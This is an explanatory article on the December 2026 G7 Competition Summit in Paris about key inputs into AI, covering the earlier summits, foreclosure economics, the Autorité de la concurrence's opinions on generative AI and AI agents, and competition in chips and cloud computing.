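# The G7 Competition Summit on Key Inputs into Artificial Intelligence, Paris, December 2026

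## The Paris meeting of 4 December 2026 and the authorities behind it

The 2026 G7 Competition Summit took place in Paris on 4 December. The summit has been a yearly meeting of competition authorities since 2021. These are the public agencies that enforce the laws against cartels, abuses of monopoly and harmful mergers. They come from the G7 countries and the European Union, and government representatives now attend as well. The 2026 summit was about key inputs into artificial intelligence. A key input is something an AI developer needs to compete and cannot easily replace or make itself. Advanced chips are the usual example. Competition authorities care about such inputs because a company that controls one may be able to decide who else can build AI, and at what price.

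### What is on record about the meeting

Little about the Paris summit is public so far. The main source is *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice of a few lines that the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), France's independent competition authority, published on the day of the summit. The Autorité hosted the summit with the DGCCRF, the Economy Ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control. The French version of the notice, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), shows that government representatives also took part alongside the competition authorities.

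The notice contains no agenda, list of delegations or outcome, and links to a press release of the same date. No communiqué from Paris or statement by another delegation had surfaced by 5 December, so any account of commitments made there would be guesswork for now. A communiqué may still appear, but past practice gives little reason to assume it will. *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers’ Meetings*, a list kept by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, includes communiqués for only the 2023 and 2024 meetings.

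The nearest thing to an agenda is a statement that the G7 digital and technology ministers made in Paris on 29 May 2026, six months before the summit. They welcomed a coming "G7 Digital Competition Summit" that would "examine competition in AI inputs, e.g., computing power, data, energy, and talent" and build on discussions already under way among the competition authorities. The December meeting matches this description in its broad subject but may differ in the details. The ministers gave the four inputs only as examples, and the competition authorities, not the ministers, were to hold the discussion. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to the summit's subject, but it is not evidence of what the delegations discussed or how much time they gave each input.

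It is also uncertain who attended, and the French notice does not settle whether the American agencies sent anyone to Paris. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists the delegations at the previous summit, in Ottawa in October 2025, as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The United States is not on the list, and the Autorité gave no reason. Several of the largest suppliers of AI chips and cloud services are American, so a discussion of AI inputs without the American agencies would lack the home authorities of the companies most concerned.

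### The G7 and its competition authorities

The G7 is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The foreign ministers' meeting of November 2026 had this usual composition. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement following the G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Paris* (2026) lists the seven ministers and the EU's High Representative as signatories.

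The G7 presidency passes to a different country each calendar year, and that country hosts the meetings and largely chooses their subjects. France held it in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. In addition to the leaders' summit, ministers for finance, foreign affairs, digital policy and other fields hold meetings. The competition meetings have had close ties to the digital ministers, who have announced several of them in advance. This is why a declaration that otherwise covers AI adoption, energy use and children's safety online contains a sentence about a competition summit.

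None of these meetings makes binding law. The G7 has no legislature or court, and no authority can fine a company for ignoring a G7 communiqué. Any agreement reached in Paris would take effect only through each participant's own actions at home, under its own statutes and subject to its own courts.

The G7 has nine competition authorities:

- Canada: the Competition Bureau
- France: the Autorité de la concurrence
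- Germany: the Bundeskartellamt
- Italy: the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato
- Japan: the Japan Fair Trade Commission
- United Kingdom: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)
- United States: the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- European Union: the European Commission's Directorate-General for Competition

The American agencies share enforcement of one body of federal law. The European Commission applies EU competition law across the Union, and the French, German and Italian authorities apply it alongside their national laws.

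Government policymakers attend alongside the competition authorities because the two groups have different powers. An independent authority can open a case against a company under existing law, but it can gain new powers only if a government proposes a law and a parliament passes it. The division is less clear in some jurisdictions. The US Department of Justice is itself a government department, and the European Commission both enforces competition law and proposes new legislation. Canada's Competition Bureau (2021) called the 2021 meeting an "Enforcers Summit". The German hosts widened it to include policymakers in 2022. They explained in the G7's *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2022) that enforcers and policymakers needed to tell each other about successes and about gaps in enforcement or legislation, because digital markets were changing quickly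 and many reforms were under way.

Much of that reform consists of ex ante rules, which impose duties in advance on large companies that a public authority has designated, so that the authority need not first prove an infringement. Delegates at the 2023 Tokyo summit gave much the same reason for meeting jointly, writing in the G7's *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023) that it was increasingly important both to use existing enforcement tools and to develop new policies or regulatory frameworks. For this reason, a competition authority shared the role of host with a ministry or another government office in Berlin, Tokyo, Ottawa and Paris.

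### How AI inputs became the subject

The competition meetings began as a French initiative in 2019 and did not turn to AI in earnest until 2023.

| Date | Place | Main subject | Principal joint documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 June 2019 | Paris | Competition law in the digital economy | Common understanding |
| 29–30 November 2021 | London | Digital markets | First compendium |
| 12 October 2022 | Berlin | Digital markets and law reform | Updated compendium |
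| 8 November 2023 | Tokyo | Digital markets and emerging technologies | Communiqué, updated compendium |
| 3–4 October 2024 | Rome | Generative AI | Communiqué, discussion paper |
| 1–2 October 2025 | Ottawa | Algorithmic pricing | Updated compendium |
| 4 December 2026 | Paris | Key inputs into AI | None known by 5 December |

The agencies negotiated the 2019 text. In July of that year, the Autorité de la concurrence (2019) reported to the G7 finance ministers at Chantilly that each agency had contributed material and that they had then looked for the widest consensus all of them could fully endorse. The heads of the authorities had adopted the text in Paris on 5 June. Its overall message, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Tackling the global challenges of digital markets*, was that competition law generally gave the authorities the tools and flexibility to deal with anticompetitive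 conduct in the digital economy.

That confidence had weakened by the time they next met, in London in 2021. According to Freshfields, the authorities now saw a growing consensus that they needed more powers and that existing approaches should be modernised or strengthened. They published a 109-page compendium in which each authority described its cases, its new specialist teams and the reforms under discussion in its country. The Autorité de la concurrence (2021) listed Australia, India, South Africa and South Korea as guest contributors. When the same thirteen authorities updated the compendium for Berlin in 2022, they called their concerns "remarkably similar". They also thought that so many agencies had never before given priority to the same markets and the same kinds of conduct. Those markets were digital advertising, app stores and online marketplaces. The authorities were still trying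 to understand algorithms and "next generation technologies".

In Tokyo the delegates adopted a communiqué for the first time, as the Autorité de la concurrence noted. In it they identified three AI inputs: massive amounts of data, a workforce skilled in fields such as machine learning, and computational resources, including cloud services. They wrote that developers without access to these inputs might be unable to compete, which could reduce innovation and harm consumers. They also warned that established technology companies in control of the inputs could use that control against rivals, or could use acquisitions and partnerships to entrench themselves.

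Most of the May 2026 list is three years old, but energy is new. The digital ministers did not explain why they included it, but elsewhere in their declaration they expected wider use of AI to put growing pressure on electricity grids, and they treated secure and affordable energy as a condition for developing AI models.

Rome, in October 2024, was the first of these summits to take generative AI as its main subject, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, code and the like. The communiqué from that meeting is the fullest joint position on AI inputs that the G7 authorities are known to have adopted. In its summary, the Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024), the German authority listed the risks that the delegates had identified:

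- A few powerful suppliers hold crucial AI inputs, and some of them are already active at several levels of the market.
- Companies may extend their market power from one market into adjacent ones.
- Cooperation between large technology companies and smaller AI firms could weaken competition.

The delegates also set out guiding principles, including fair competition, open access to markets and sufficient choice. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright emphasised in its commentary, *Competition guiding principles*, that the participants considered it essential to intervene early, while AI was still in its infancy. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), the discussions in Rome also covered copyright, personal data, the risk of collusion by pricing algorithms, and how ex ante rules fit with ordinary competition law. A working group of the authorities had prepared a discussion paper over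 the year, and the OECD, the research and policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, contributed a note on the combined effect of ex ante rules and competition law.

The Rome communiqué matters mainly because of who joined it. The FTC and the Department of Justice both took part, and Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was among those who issued it. It is weaker as evidence about AI markets, because the delegates described what concentrated control of inputs could do. They did not find that any particular company had broken the law, a finding that would not belong in a communiqué.

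The Ottawa meeting moved away from inputs to algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices automatically. The worry is that sellers using such software may charge more than they would if they competed properly, perhaps without ever talking to one another. The Paris meeting concerns what it takes to produce AI, rather than what businesses do with algorithms. Benoît Cœuré, the president of the Autorité de la concurrence, said in Ottawa that France would be pleased to host a competition meeting in 2026, but he did not name a subject in the statement the Autorité published.

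The digital ministers also did not explain in May why they wanted inputs examined, though the politics of the French presidency offers some context. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported growing European calls for "tech sovereignty" in June, as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due to join the G7 leaders in France. Those calls may not explain the competition summit, because they concern which country a supplier belongs to. Competition law is about whether customers have a real choice of suppliers, so a European company that dominated the supply of some input would be as much of a problem as an American one.

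### The stages of AI supply

The AI supply chain helps explain the concern from Rome about companies "at several levels". It begins with hardware. Some companies design the specialised chips that do the calculations for AI, others manufacture them, and others make the memory that goes with them. Data-centre operators install these chips by the thousand in buildings that need cooling, network connections and a great deal of electricity. Cloud providers then rent out the computing power over the internet, so AI developers can use it without owning the machines. Some developers build or lease data centres instead.

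At the next stage, developers use computing power, data and the work of specialised researchers and engineers to train a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve as the basis for many products. Training produces the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer may keep the parameters private and sell access to the model, or publish them as an open-weight model that others can run and adapt. Either way, running the model after training also takes computing power, because each answer requires calculation.

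The last stage of the chain is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants and programs that check contracts. A small company that sells contract-checking software might pay a developer for access to a foundation model. The developer pays a cloud provider for computing power, and the cloud provider buys chips and electricity. A shortage or price rise at an early stage can therefore affect every later one.

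Many companies operate at more than one stage of the chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and office software. An independent developer that rents computing power from Google is therefore buying from a competitor. This can work well for both sides, and vertical integration often lowers costs. But it may also give the supplier a reason to treat that customer badly. Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a company shuts out its competitors or raises their costs in this way.

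### Market power, dominance and merger control

The central concept here is market power, which the G7 authorities defined in their 2022 compendium as the ability to price profitably above the competitive level. They used price as shorthand for the various ways a company can use such power, so worse quality or slower innovation at the same price would also count. If a cloud provider raises its rental prices by a tenth, it has little market power if so many customers leave that the increase loses money, but a lot if most stay because they have nowhere else to go.

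To apply the test, an authority must normally first define the market by asking which products customers would accept as substitutes. A provider with a large share of the market for one kind of chip may have a small share of the market for all chips, and many cases depend on which market is the right one. A large market share is only an indication, and it means less where new competitors can enter easily than where they face barriers such as very high initial costs.

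Network effects are often a further barrier in digital markets. A service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, so the largest service attracts still more users. A market with strong network effects can "tip", leaving one company or a few with nearly all of it. The G7 delegates in Tokyo feared that AI markets could tip, with control over data as an added obstacle to newcomers. This was a prediction at the time, and it might hold for some stages of AI supply but not others.

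Under European law, a company is dominant when its market power is strong enough to bring special duties towards competitors and customers. A company may legally hold a dominant position but may not abuse it, and conduct that would be acceptable from a small company may be an abuse by a dominant one. American law uses a related concept, monopoly power, and has its own tests for whether a company has gained or kept that power unlawfully.

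Four kinds of conduct that the delegates in Tokyo singled out often involve inputs. Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another, for example a scarce chip only to buyers of the same company's networking equipment. Bundling means selling several products as a package, often at a discount that a competitor with only one product cannot match. Exclusive dealing binds a customer or supplier to a single partner. A company engages in self-preferencing when it favours its own products over those of rivals who depend on its services. All four also have ordinary commercial uses, so an authority must examine the effects in the particular market before it can object.

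Merger control works earlier, because companies that plan a merger or acquisition above certain size thresholds must notify the authority, which can block the deal or attach conditions to it. The authority has to predict how the deal would affect the market, which is hard when the target is a young company with little revenue. One fear is the "killer acquisition", in which an established company buys a future rival to eliminate it. Thresholds based on turnover can miss such deals. According to the 2022 compendium, many of the authorities had already blocked or imposed remedies on digital mergers, in some cases because of what the merged company could do with its data and in others because the target was a potential rival. Many contributors also described reforms to bring more digital deals under review.

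Much of what competition authorities publish about AI comes from market studies. In a market study, an authority collects information from companies to examine how a whole market works, describes the problems it sees and usually makes recommendations. It does not accuse anyone of an infringement or impose fines. An enforcement case, by contrast, targets particular companies and conduct. The authority has to show that the conduct broke a specific legal rule, the companies can defend themselves, and a court can review the outcome.

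A French example of the second kind involves data, an AI input. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the Autorité found in decision 24-D-03 that Google had trained its model Gemini, formerly called Bard, on content from press agencies and publishers without notifying them or giving them an effective way to opt out. A market study could not have made this finding about one company's past conduct, but the decision does not show whether AI developers in general can get the data they need.

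## When an input gives its supplier power over competitors

An AI developer may struggle to get an input because it is expensive, because demand exceeds supply, or because the supplier is reluctant to sell to a competitor. Any of these can keep a developer out of a market. Competition authorities are mainly interested in the last, and a high price or a long waiting list does not prove that a supplier is reluctant to sell to competitors.

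### What counts as a key input

An input is key for a developer if the developer cannot offer a competitive product without it, cannot buy an adequate substitute, and cannot make the input itself cheaply and quickly enough to compete. Running a model always takes electricity, but a data centre that can buy from many generators does not depend on any one of them.

Whether an input gives its supplier power over competitors also depends on what the developer wants to sell. In the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on AI agents, the term "agent" covers chatbots as well as programs that carry out tasks for a user. To offer one, a company needs a foundation model, good data, and computing power to run the model. A company that rents another developer's model doesn't have to train its own, but the rented model may then be a key input. Amazon and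 Apple use outside models in some of their products, although the Autorité thought that in principle they had the resources to train their own. A start-up without those resources could be in a much weaker position under the same contract.

An input can be expensive without being a key one. The Autorité cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a single AI answer cost 4 US cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026. These are different products, so the comparison mostly shows how much more work agents now do. If all developers can buy the computing power for such tasks from competing suppliers, they may struggle to pay for it, but no supplier has power over them. High costs can still favour rich companies, but the remedy would then be more finance or cheaper technology, and competition authorities may have nobody to bring a case against.

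Scarcity can also raise prices far above cost, even when no single supplier is to blame. The shortage is temporary if suppliers expand and customers can switch between them as new capacity arrives. Even a temporary shortage can do lasting harm, because a start-up that cannot get computing power for a year may not survive until supply recovers, and a supplier that has to ration its output can choose whom to serve.

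Not every useful asset is a key input. In its contribution to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), France cites the retailer Carrefour, which draws on data from 10 billion transactions. This data probably gives Carrefour an advantage, but other large retailers record their own sales, and the French contribution does not show that they need Carrefour's data to compete.

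A default place on a phone is a distribution channel, which brings a finished product to users, rather than an input used to make the product. Google's agent Gemini can come preinstalled on Android phones, and Microsoft builds its agent Copilot into Word and Excel. A rival agent might be just as good and still reach few people. More chips would not help its developer much, so an authority that confuses a distribution problem with an input problem is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

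Inputs and distribution channels sometimes overlap. Developers can improve an agent with data about how people use it, so a good channel also supplies an input. Companies building agents obtain models through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock, and model developers use the same marketplaces to find customers.

### Why an "essential facility" is something narrower

A key input is easy to confuse with an essential facility, which is a stricter legal concept. Under the essential facilities doctrine, a dominant company may have to share something it owns with its competitors. Courts apply the doctrine sparingly because a company has less reason to build something it must share, and its competitors have less reason to build their own.

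In the leading European case, Oscar Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian daily, asked a larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver its paper through Mediaprint's home-delivery network for a fee, and Mediaprint refused. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. The Court also held that the test was whether a second network would be viable for a daily with a circulation comparable to that of Mediaprint's papers, not whether a paper of Bronner's size could afford one.

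Most AI inputs would probably fail this test, because some inferior alternative usually exists. But later judgments have limited where it applies. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court did not require indispensability where a dominant company gave access on unfair terms. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, it did not require indispensability where a company had developed a platform intending to let third parties use it. Cloud providers and developers that sell access to their models have arguably done this. American law provides less support for requiring access. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised the doctrine and declined to adopt or reject it.

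*L'Intelligence Artificielle générative et actifs concurrentiels critiques* (Marty, 2024) applies the idea to generative AI and discusses whether data are essential to it. Marty thinks the technology could either weaken the companies at the centre of today's digital ecosystems or let them extend their control.

### The foreclosure argument

An authority can worry about a key input without thinking that it is an essential facility. The argument that a supplier will use the input to shut out competitors makes five claims:

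1. Competitors need the input.
2. They have no good substitute for it.
3. The supplier can withhold it, raise its price or make it worse.
4. The supplier earns more by doing so.
5. Users end up worse off.

Competition authorities usually assess this argument with a test of ability and incentive. Claims 1 to 3 concern whether the supplier can foreclose competitors, claim 4 whether it has a reason to, and claim 5 the effect on the market. The argument fails if any of these claims is false. The European Commission set out the test in its 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies at different stages of supply. Abuse cases have different legal rules, but the same economic reasoning applies.

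An authority can easily overstate what competitors need, because AI methods change quickly and a resource that seems necessary one year may be optional the next. For example, a company can now launch an agent by renting a model instead of training one. The Autorité accepted this and found that barriers to entry were lower for agents than for models. But the company still needs access to a model and the computing power to run it, which it pays for either directly or as part of the price of the model. An authority therefore has to reassess what is necessary each time the technology changes.

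Agent developers seem to have many models to choose from, though a count of models exaggerates the choice. Amazon's Bedrock offers more than 100 models and Google's Model Garden more than 200, and the Autorité noted that the best open-weight models were approaching the leading proprietary ones. This is strong evidence that developers have alternatives. But some models are sold in only a few places. When the Autorité compared five cloud marketplaces in June 2026, only Google's offered Gemini 3 and only Amazon's offered the Nova models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not from the French providers OVH and Scaleway. The Autorité also thought that open models might not be enough to keep a company competitive in the long run. A supplier's power depends on how much a developer would lose by moving to the next-best option, including the cost of rebuilding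 its product around a new model.

A supplier with competitors gains little by refusing to sell, because the customer will buy from one of them. Long contracts may also prevent it from refusing. It can do more damage when it controls the interface through which customers use the input. According to the Autorité, dependence is greatest when an agent developer uses a model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The supplier then controls the model's performance and updates and may be able to raise the price. Some suppliers also forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. A developer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines faces much less risk.

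In June 2026 the US government ordered that non-Americans lose access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. The order was an export control unrelated to foreclosure, but it showed how suddenly customers can lose a model they access remotely. Using several models gives customers some protection. The Autorité cites the utility company Veolia, which uses almost every foundation model on Amazon's Bedrock platform. That makes Veolia less dependent on any one developer, though perhaps no less dependent on Amazon.

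### When does foreclosure pay?

Economists associated with the University of Chicago raised a powerful objection to the idea that suppliers gain by foreclosing rivals. A supplier that already has a monopoly over an input can profit by charging a high price for it. If a rival makes a better product than the supplier does, the supplier may earn more by selling to that rival and sharing in its success than by refusing and losing the sales.

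The objection holds under some conditions. It is weaker if a regulator or contract limits the input price, or if the rival might later make the input itself and compete with the supplier at both stages. It is also weaker if the supplier earns much more from its own users than from selling to the rival. The answer then depends on the numbers, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a supplier sells an input to a rival that has 100 customers and needs one unit for each. The supplier earns 20 on each unit, or 2,000 in all. It also runs a competing service and earns 60 on each customer the service wins, counting the profit on both the input and the service. If it refuses to supply the rival, the rival closes. The supplier then loses the 2,000 but gains 60 for each of the rival's customers who switches to its own service. The rest go to other companies or stop using such services.

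Refusal is therefore profitable only if more than a third of the customers switch to the supplier, because 20 is a third of 60. If 25% switch, the supplier gains 1,500 and ends up 500 worse off. If 40% switch, it gains 2,400 and ends up 400 better off. Economists call the share of customers who switch to the supplier the diversion ratio. An authority can try to estimate it from surveys, or from what customers did during past outages and price changes.

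Now suppose the supplier keeps selling but raises its price by 3, and so earns 23 on each unit. The rival passes on some of the increase and loses 20 customers. The supplier now earns 1,840 from the rival, 160 less than before. A supplier with no service of its own would not raise its price. But this supplier also wins some of the 20 customers the rival lost, and earns 60 on each.

| Supplier's choice | 25% of departing customers switch to it | 40% switch to it |
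| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to supply | 1,500 − 2,000 = −500 | 2,400 − 2,000 = +400 |
| Raise the price by 3 | 300 − 160 = +140 | 480 − 160 = +320 |

If 25% of the rival's departing customers come to the supplier, a refusal would lose the supplier money, but the price rise would be profitable. It remains profitable as long as that share is above about 13%. An authority that looked only for refusals would therefore miss cases in which the supplier has good reason to raise its rival's costs but keep it in business.

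The European Commission's case against Meta over WhatsApp partly fits this pattern, although it concerns a channel rather than an input. In January 2026 Meta shut competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp's interface for businesses. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Meta later replaced the ban with fees, and the Commission found in April that these had the same practical effect. In June the Commission issued an interim order requiring Meta to restore access while it continues to investigate whether Meta broke the law.

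The example leaves out scarcity and reputation, which could change the result. If there is a shortage and other buyers would take 50 of the refused units at the same profit, refusing costs only 1,000 and pays if 17 of the 100 customers switch. A shortage can therefore make foreclosure cheaper even when the supplier did nothing to cause the shortage. Damage to the supplier's reputation can make foreclosure more expensive, because a cloud provider that cuts off one AI developer may frighten the others. With no shortage and a 40% diversion ratio, a further loss of 400 would wipe out the gain.

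### Do users end up worse off?

A supplier can profit at a competitor's expense without harming users, as often happens when companies compete on quality and price. Vertical integration can also lower prices. In the example, the rival pays the supplier a profit of 20 on every unit, while the supplier's own service can use the input at cost and may therefore charge its users less. The Autorité also recognised that people benefit from having an agent built into their office software because they do not need to keep changing applications.

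These gains count only to the extent that users receive them, and they may not last once the rival has gone. One company told the Autorité that office-software suppliers were including agents at no extra charge, well below what the agents cost to develop. It expected the suppliers to start selling the agents separately, at very high prices, once competitors had left. This account is coherent, but it is a prediction by a company that the Autorité did not name and that may have its own interests. To test it, an authority would need evidence on costs, how many users would leave if the price rose, and how easily new competitors could enter.

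A supplier may also have a legitimate reason to limit access. Amazon has blocked outside agents from its shopping site, including those of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, a smaller AI company. Amazon says it can't protect customers' data and their experience of the site unless it can see what agents are doing. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to protect its advertising revenue. Both claims could be true. An American court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred Perplexity's agent from making purchases on the site, but by July that order was on hold during an appeal. An authority facing such a dispute would have to ask whether Amazon could protect its customers with a milder measure than a ban.

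### From the 2024 opinion to the 2026 opinion

The Autorité has applied this kind of reasoning to AI in two opinions, which are close to market studies. The earlier one, Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 24-A-05 du 28 juin 2024* (2024), focused on the early stages of the generative AI supply chain. The Autorité opened the inquiry on its own initiative in February 2024, launched a public consultation the next day and published the opinion in June. It found that the main obstacles for companies developing models were getting computing power, enough good data and technical expertise. Those are three of the four inputs the G7 digital ministers named two years later.

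The Autorité de la concurrence therefore called for better access to computing power, and for a balance between paying copyright holders fairly and giving developers the data they need. It also wanted authorities to use the faster tools of competition law when they found a problem, and large technology companies to be more open about their stakes in AI developers. It thought the existing rules could be made to work better without new legislation.

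The 2026 opinion covers the other end of the chain, where agents reach their users. The Autorité again opened the inquiry itself, on 8 January 2026. About 40 companies and organisations answered its consultation, and it spoke to other public bodies, including foreign competition authorities. On 10 June it heard representatives of Google, OpenAI and several businesses that sell or publish online. The Autorité concluded from its consultation that the obstacles it had identified in 2024 remained.

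The Autorité's staff also ran an experiment in which they used the APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini to ask 350 questions that a shopper might ask and 200 follow-up questions, and recorded which websites the agents drew on. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the initial questions but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers. The Autorité warned that the results were not statistically significant. They mainly concern the power that agents may gain over shops and websites, and are of little use for judging suppliers' power over agent developers.

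The central finding on inputs was that it is easier to launch an agent than to expand one. The computing bill grows with use, and the total cost of running a model can far exceed the one-off cost of training it. Developers without their own infrastructure have to buy capacity from large companies that often compete with them. Anthropic, for example, gets computing power from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. But the companies that answered the consultation emphasized access to users even more. One said the main obstacle was often distribution rather than the models' ability.

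The six recommendations reflect this shift:

- Public authorities should fully apply the rules that already exist, try guidance before legislation, and make any new rules at EU level.
- Competition authorities should watch investments and partnerships between large technology companies and rival agent developers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the default, and how agents rank the services they recommend.
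- They should also watch the channels through which companies distribute agents. The European Commission should consider bringing cloud marketplaces for models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main set of ex ante rules for large digital platforms.
- Public bodies should help users to compare agents and make an informed choice.
- Companies should let outside agents work with their services, and let users move their data when they change agent.
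- The technical standards for shopping through agents should stay open, so that no dominant company controls them.

None of these proposals includes wider access to chips or data centres. The one on cloud marketplaces is the most closely related to the supply of inputs, because many agent developers get their models there.

The Autorité de la concurrence said in *AI agents*, the press release for its opinion, that it was not prejudging any future case. Much of the evidence consists of answers from unnamed companies, some of which compete with the companies they complained about. Collecting such answers is a reasonable way to find out where problems may lie, but they are much weaker as proof that foreclosure is happening, particularly on incentives, where an authority would need confidential figures on profits and customer switching.

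### What a combined share of 84% measures

According to the best-known figure in the 2026 opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the AI agent sector worldwide in May 2026. This is a share of the "sector" in the French text but of the "global market" in the official English summary, Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The difference matters because a market share in a competition case is calculated after an analysis of substitutes, and this figure comes from a market-research company, Sensor Tower.

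Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share at 46.4%, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, a total of 84.4%. It also reports more than 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each agent's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion in all three cases, so the percentages are almost certainly shares of the agents' combined monthly user counts. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would then count twice, and the Autorité found that many people use more than one agent.

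According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese agent DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. This figure and the previous one both show a concentrated sector, but Anthropic is among the top three only in the previous one.

Both figures count the users of finished products, not who controls the inputs. Of the leading companies, Google is vertically integrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic became large while buying much of their computing power from others. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 57 of the 84 percentage points. The Autorité observed that these two had won an important place without controlling the whole chain. If anything, this is evidence against the simplest version of the foreclosure argument, since dependence on powerful suppliers did not stop them from growing.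 It does not show that a newcomer could do the same today, because OpenAI had the advantage of being first and both companies obtained their computing power through partnerships that a smaller company might not be offered.

The combined share is not good evidence of market power either, because it combines three competitors as if they were one company. ChatGPT's share was more than half until January and had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May, which suggests that the three are taking users from one another.

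The figure could still matter indirectly for inputs. More users generate more usage data, which developers can use to improve their agents and attract more users. If smaller developers cannot get comparable data elsewhere, a developer with a large share of users today could later control an input. The Autorité took this possibility seriously but noted that the data barrier is lower for business uses, where an agent may be able to work with the customer's own records.

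OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also supply an input, because they sell access to their models to companies that build competing agents. Their power as suppliers depends on their share of model sales to other developers and on how well those developers could manage with another model. A company could have hundreds of millions of chatbot users and few developer customers, or the reverse, so the 84% does not measure their share of model sales to developers.

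## Computing power: chips, memory and cloud services

OpenAI and Anthropic became large while buying much of their computing power from other companies. Whether a smaller developer could do the same depends partly on how many suppliers it can choose from. A developer can rent from many cloud providers, but most of them rely heavily on one company's chips, and the designers of the most advanced chips all rely on the same few factories.

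Much of the recent evidence comes from a roundtable on AI infrastructure that the OECD's Competition Committee held on 4 December 2025, exactly a year before the Paris summit. Benoît Cœuré of the Autorité chaired it. According to the minutes, the OECD's *Compte rendu de la table ronde sur la concurrence* (2026), the participants set aside data and skills to concentrate on physical infrastructure.

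The table draws mainly on those minutes. The two market shares come from an OECD policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Both are for 2023, so they may be well out of date.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Main barriers to entry | Main substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia (90% of GPUs in 2023), AMD | Research costs, know-how, existing software | Cloud providers' own chips |
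| Manufacture of the most advanced AI chips | TSMC, Samsung | Cost of factories, long lead times, scarce equipment | Less advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Cost of factories, long lead times | None for training in the cloud |
| Chip software | Nvidia (CUDA), AMD (ROCm) | Existing programs and skills | Open-source tools that work with several chips |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom and others | Need to work with other makers' chips and software | Equipment built to open standards |
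| Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (74% of all cloud services in 2023) | Capital, scale, customers' switching costs | Smaller cloud providers, own data centres |

### Chips and memory

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris, told the roundtable that Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs had stayed fairly stable while the market grew very fast. He said this was because research is expensive, large producers have lower unit costs, Nvidia has built up know-how, and customers value the software that comes with its chips.

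The 90% share covers only GPUs, so it leaves out a growing group of competitors. Google designs a different kind of AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon and Microsoft also design their own chips. These companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor specialist at the OECD, said they were developing chips partly to depend less on Nvidia. Nvidia's share of all AI chips is therefore probably lower than its share of GPUs. For a long time, though, developers could use TPUs only by renting them from Google. By the time of the roundtable, Google had begun trying to sell its latest chip to outside customers. If Google succeeds, an authority would have a stronger reason to count TPUs and GPUs in the same market.

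The cloud providers' chips are the most serious alternative to Nvidia's, but they do not remove the bottlenecks further up the supply chain. Cloud providers generally design their chips with specialists such as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, and pay others to make them. Kleinhans said that only Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung could make leading AI chips at the necessary scale. These two often depend on one to three companies worldwide for a particular machine, chemical or type of silicon wafer. A new chip designer gives customers another seller to bargain with, but does not increase the number of chips if the factories are already full.

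A high market share is not enough to support the foreclosure argument, as TSMC's position shows. The company makes chips for others and does not sell its own designs, so it has no chip business to favour over its customers. It could still charge high prices or expand slowly. The delegation of Chinese Taipei, the name under which Taiwan takes part in OECD meetings, said that both TSMC's business model and its cautious approach to expansion were relevant to a competition analysis.

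Further up the chain, chip designers need specialised software. The Korea Fair Trade Commission reviewed the merger of Synopsys and Ansys, two suppliers of such software, and found that the merged company would have more than half of each of three markets. It approved the deal in March 2025 on condition that the companies sell some of the overlapping businesses. It also considered whether the merged company would exclude competitors by bundling its products, but rejected that concern, partly because customers preferred to combine the best products from different suppliers and international standards kept those products compatible.

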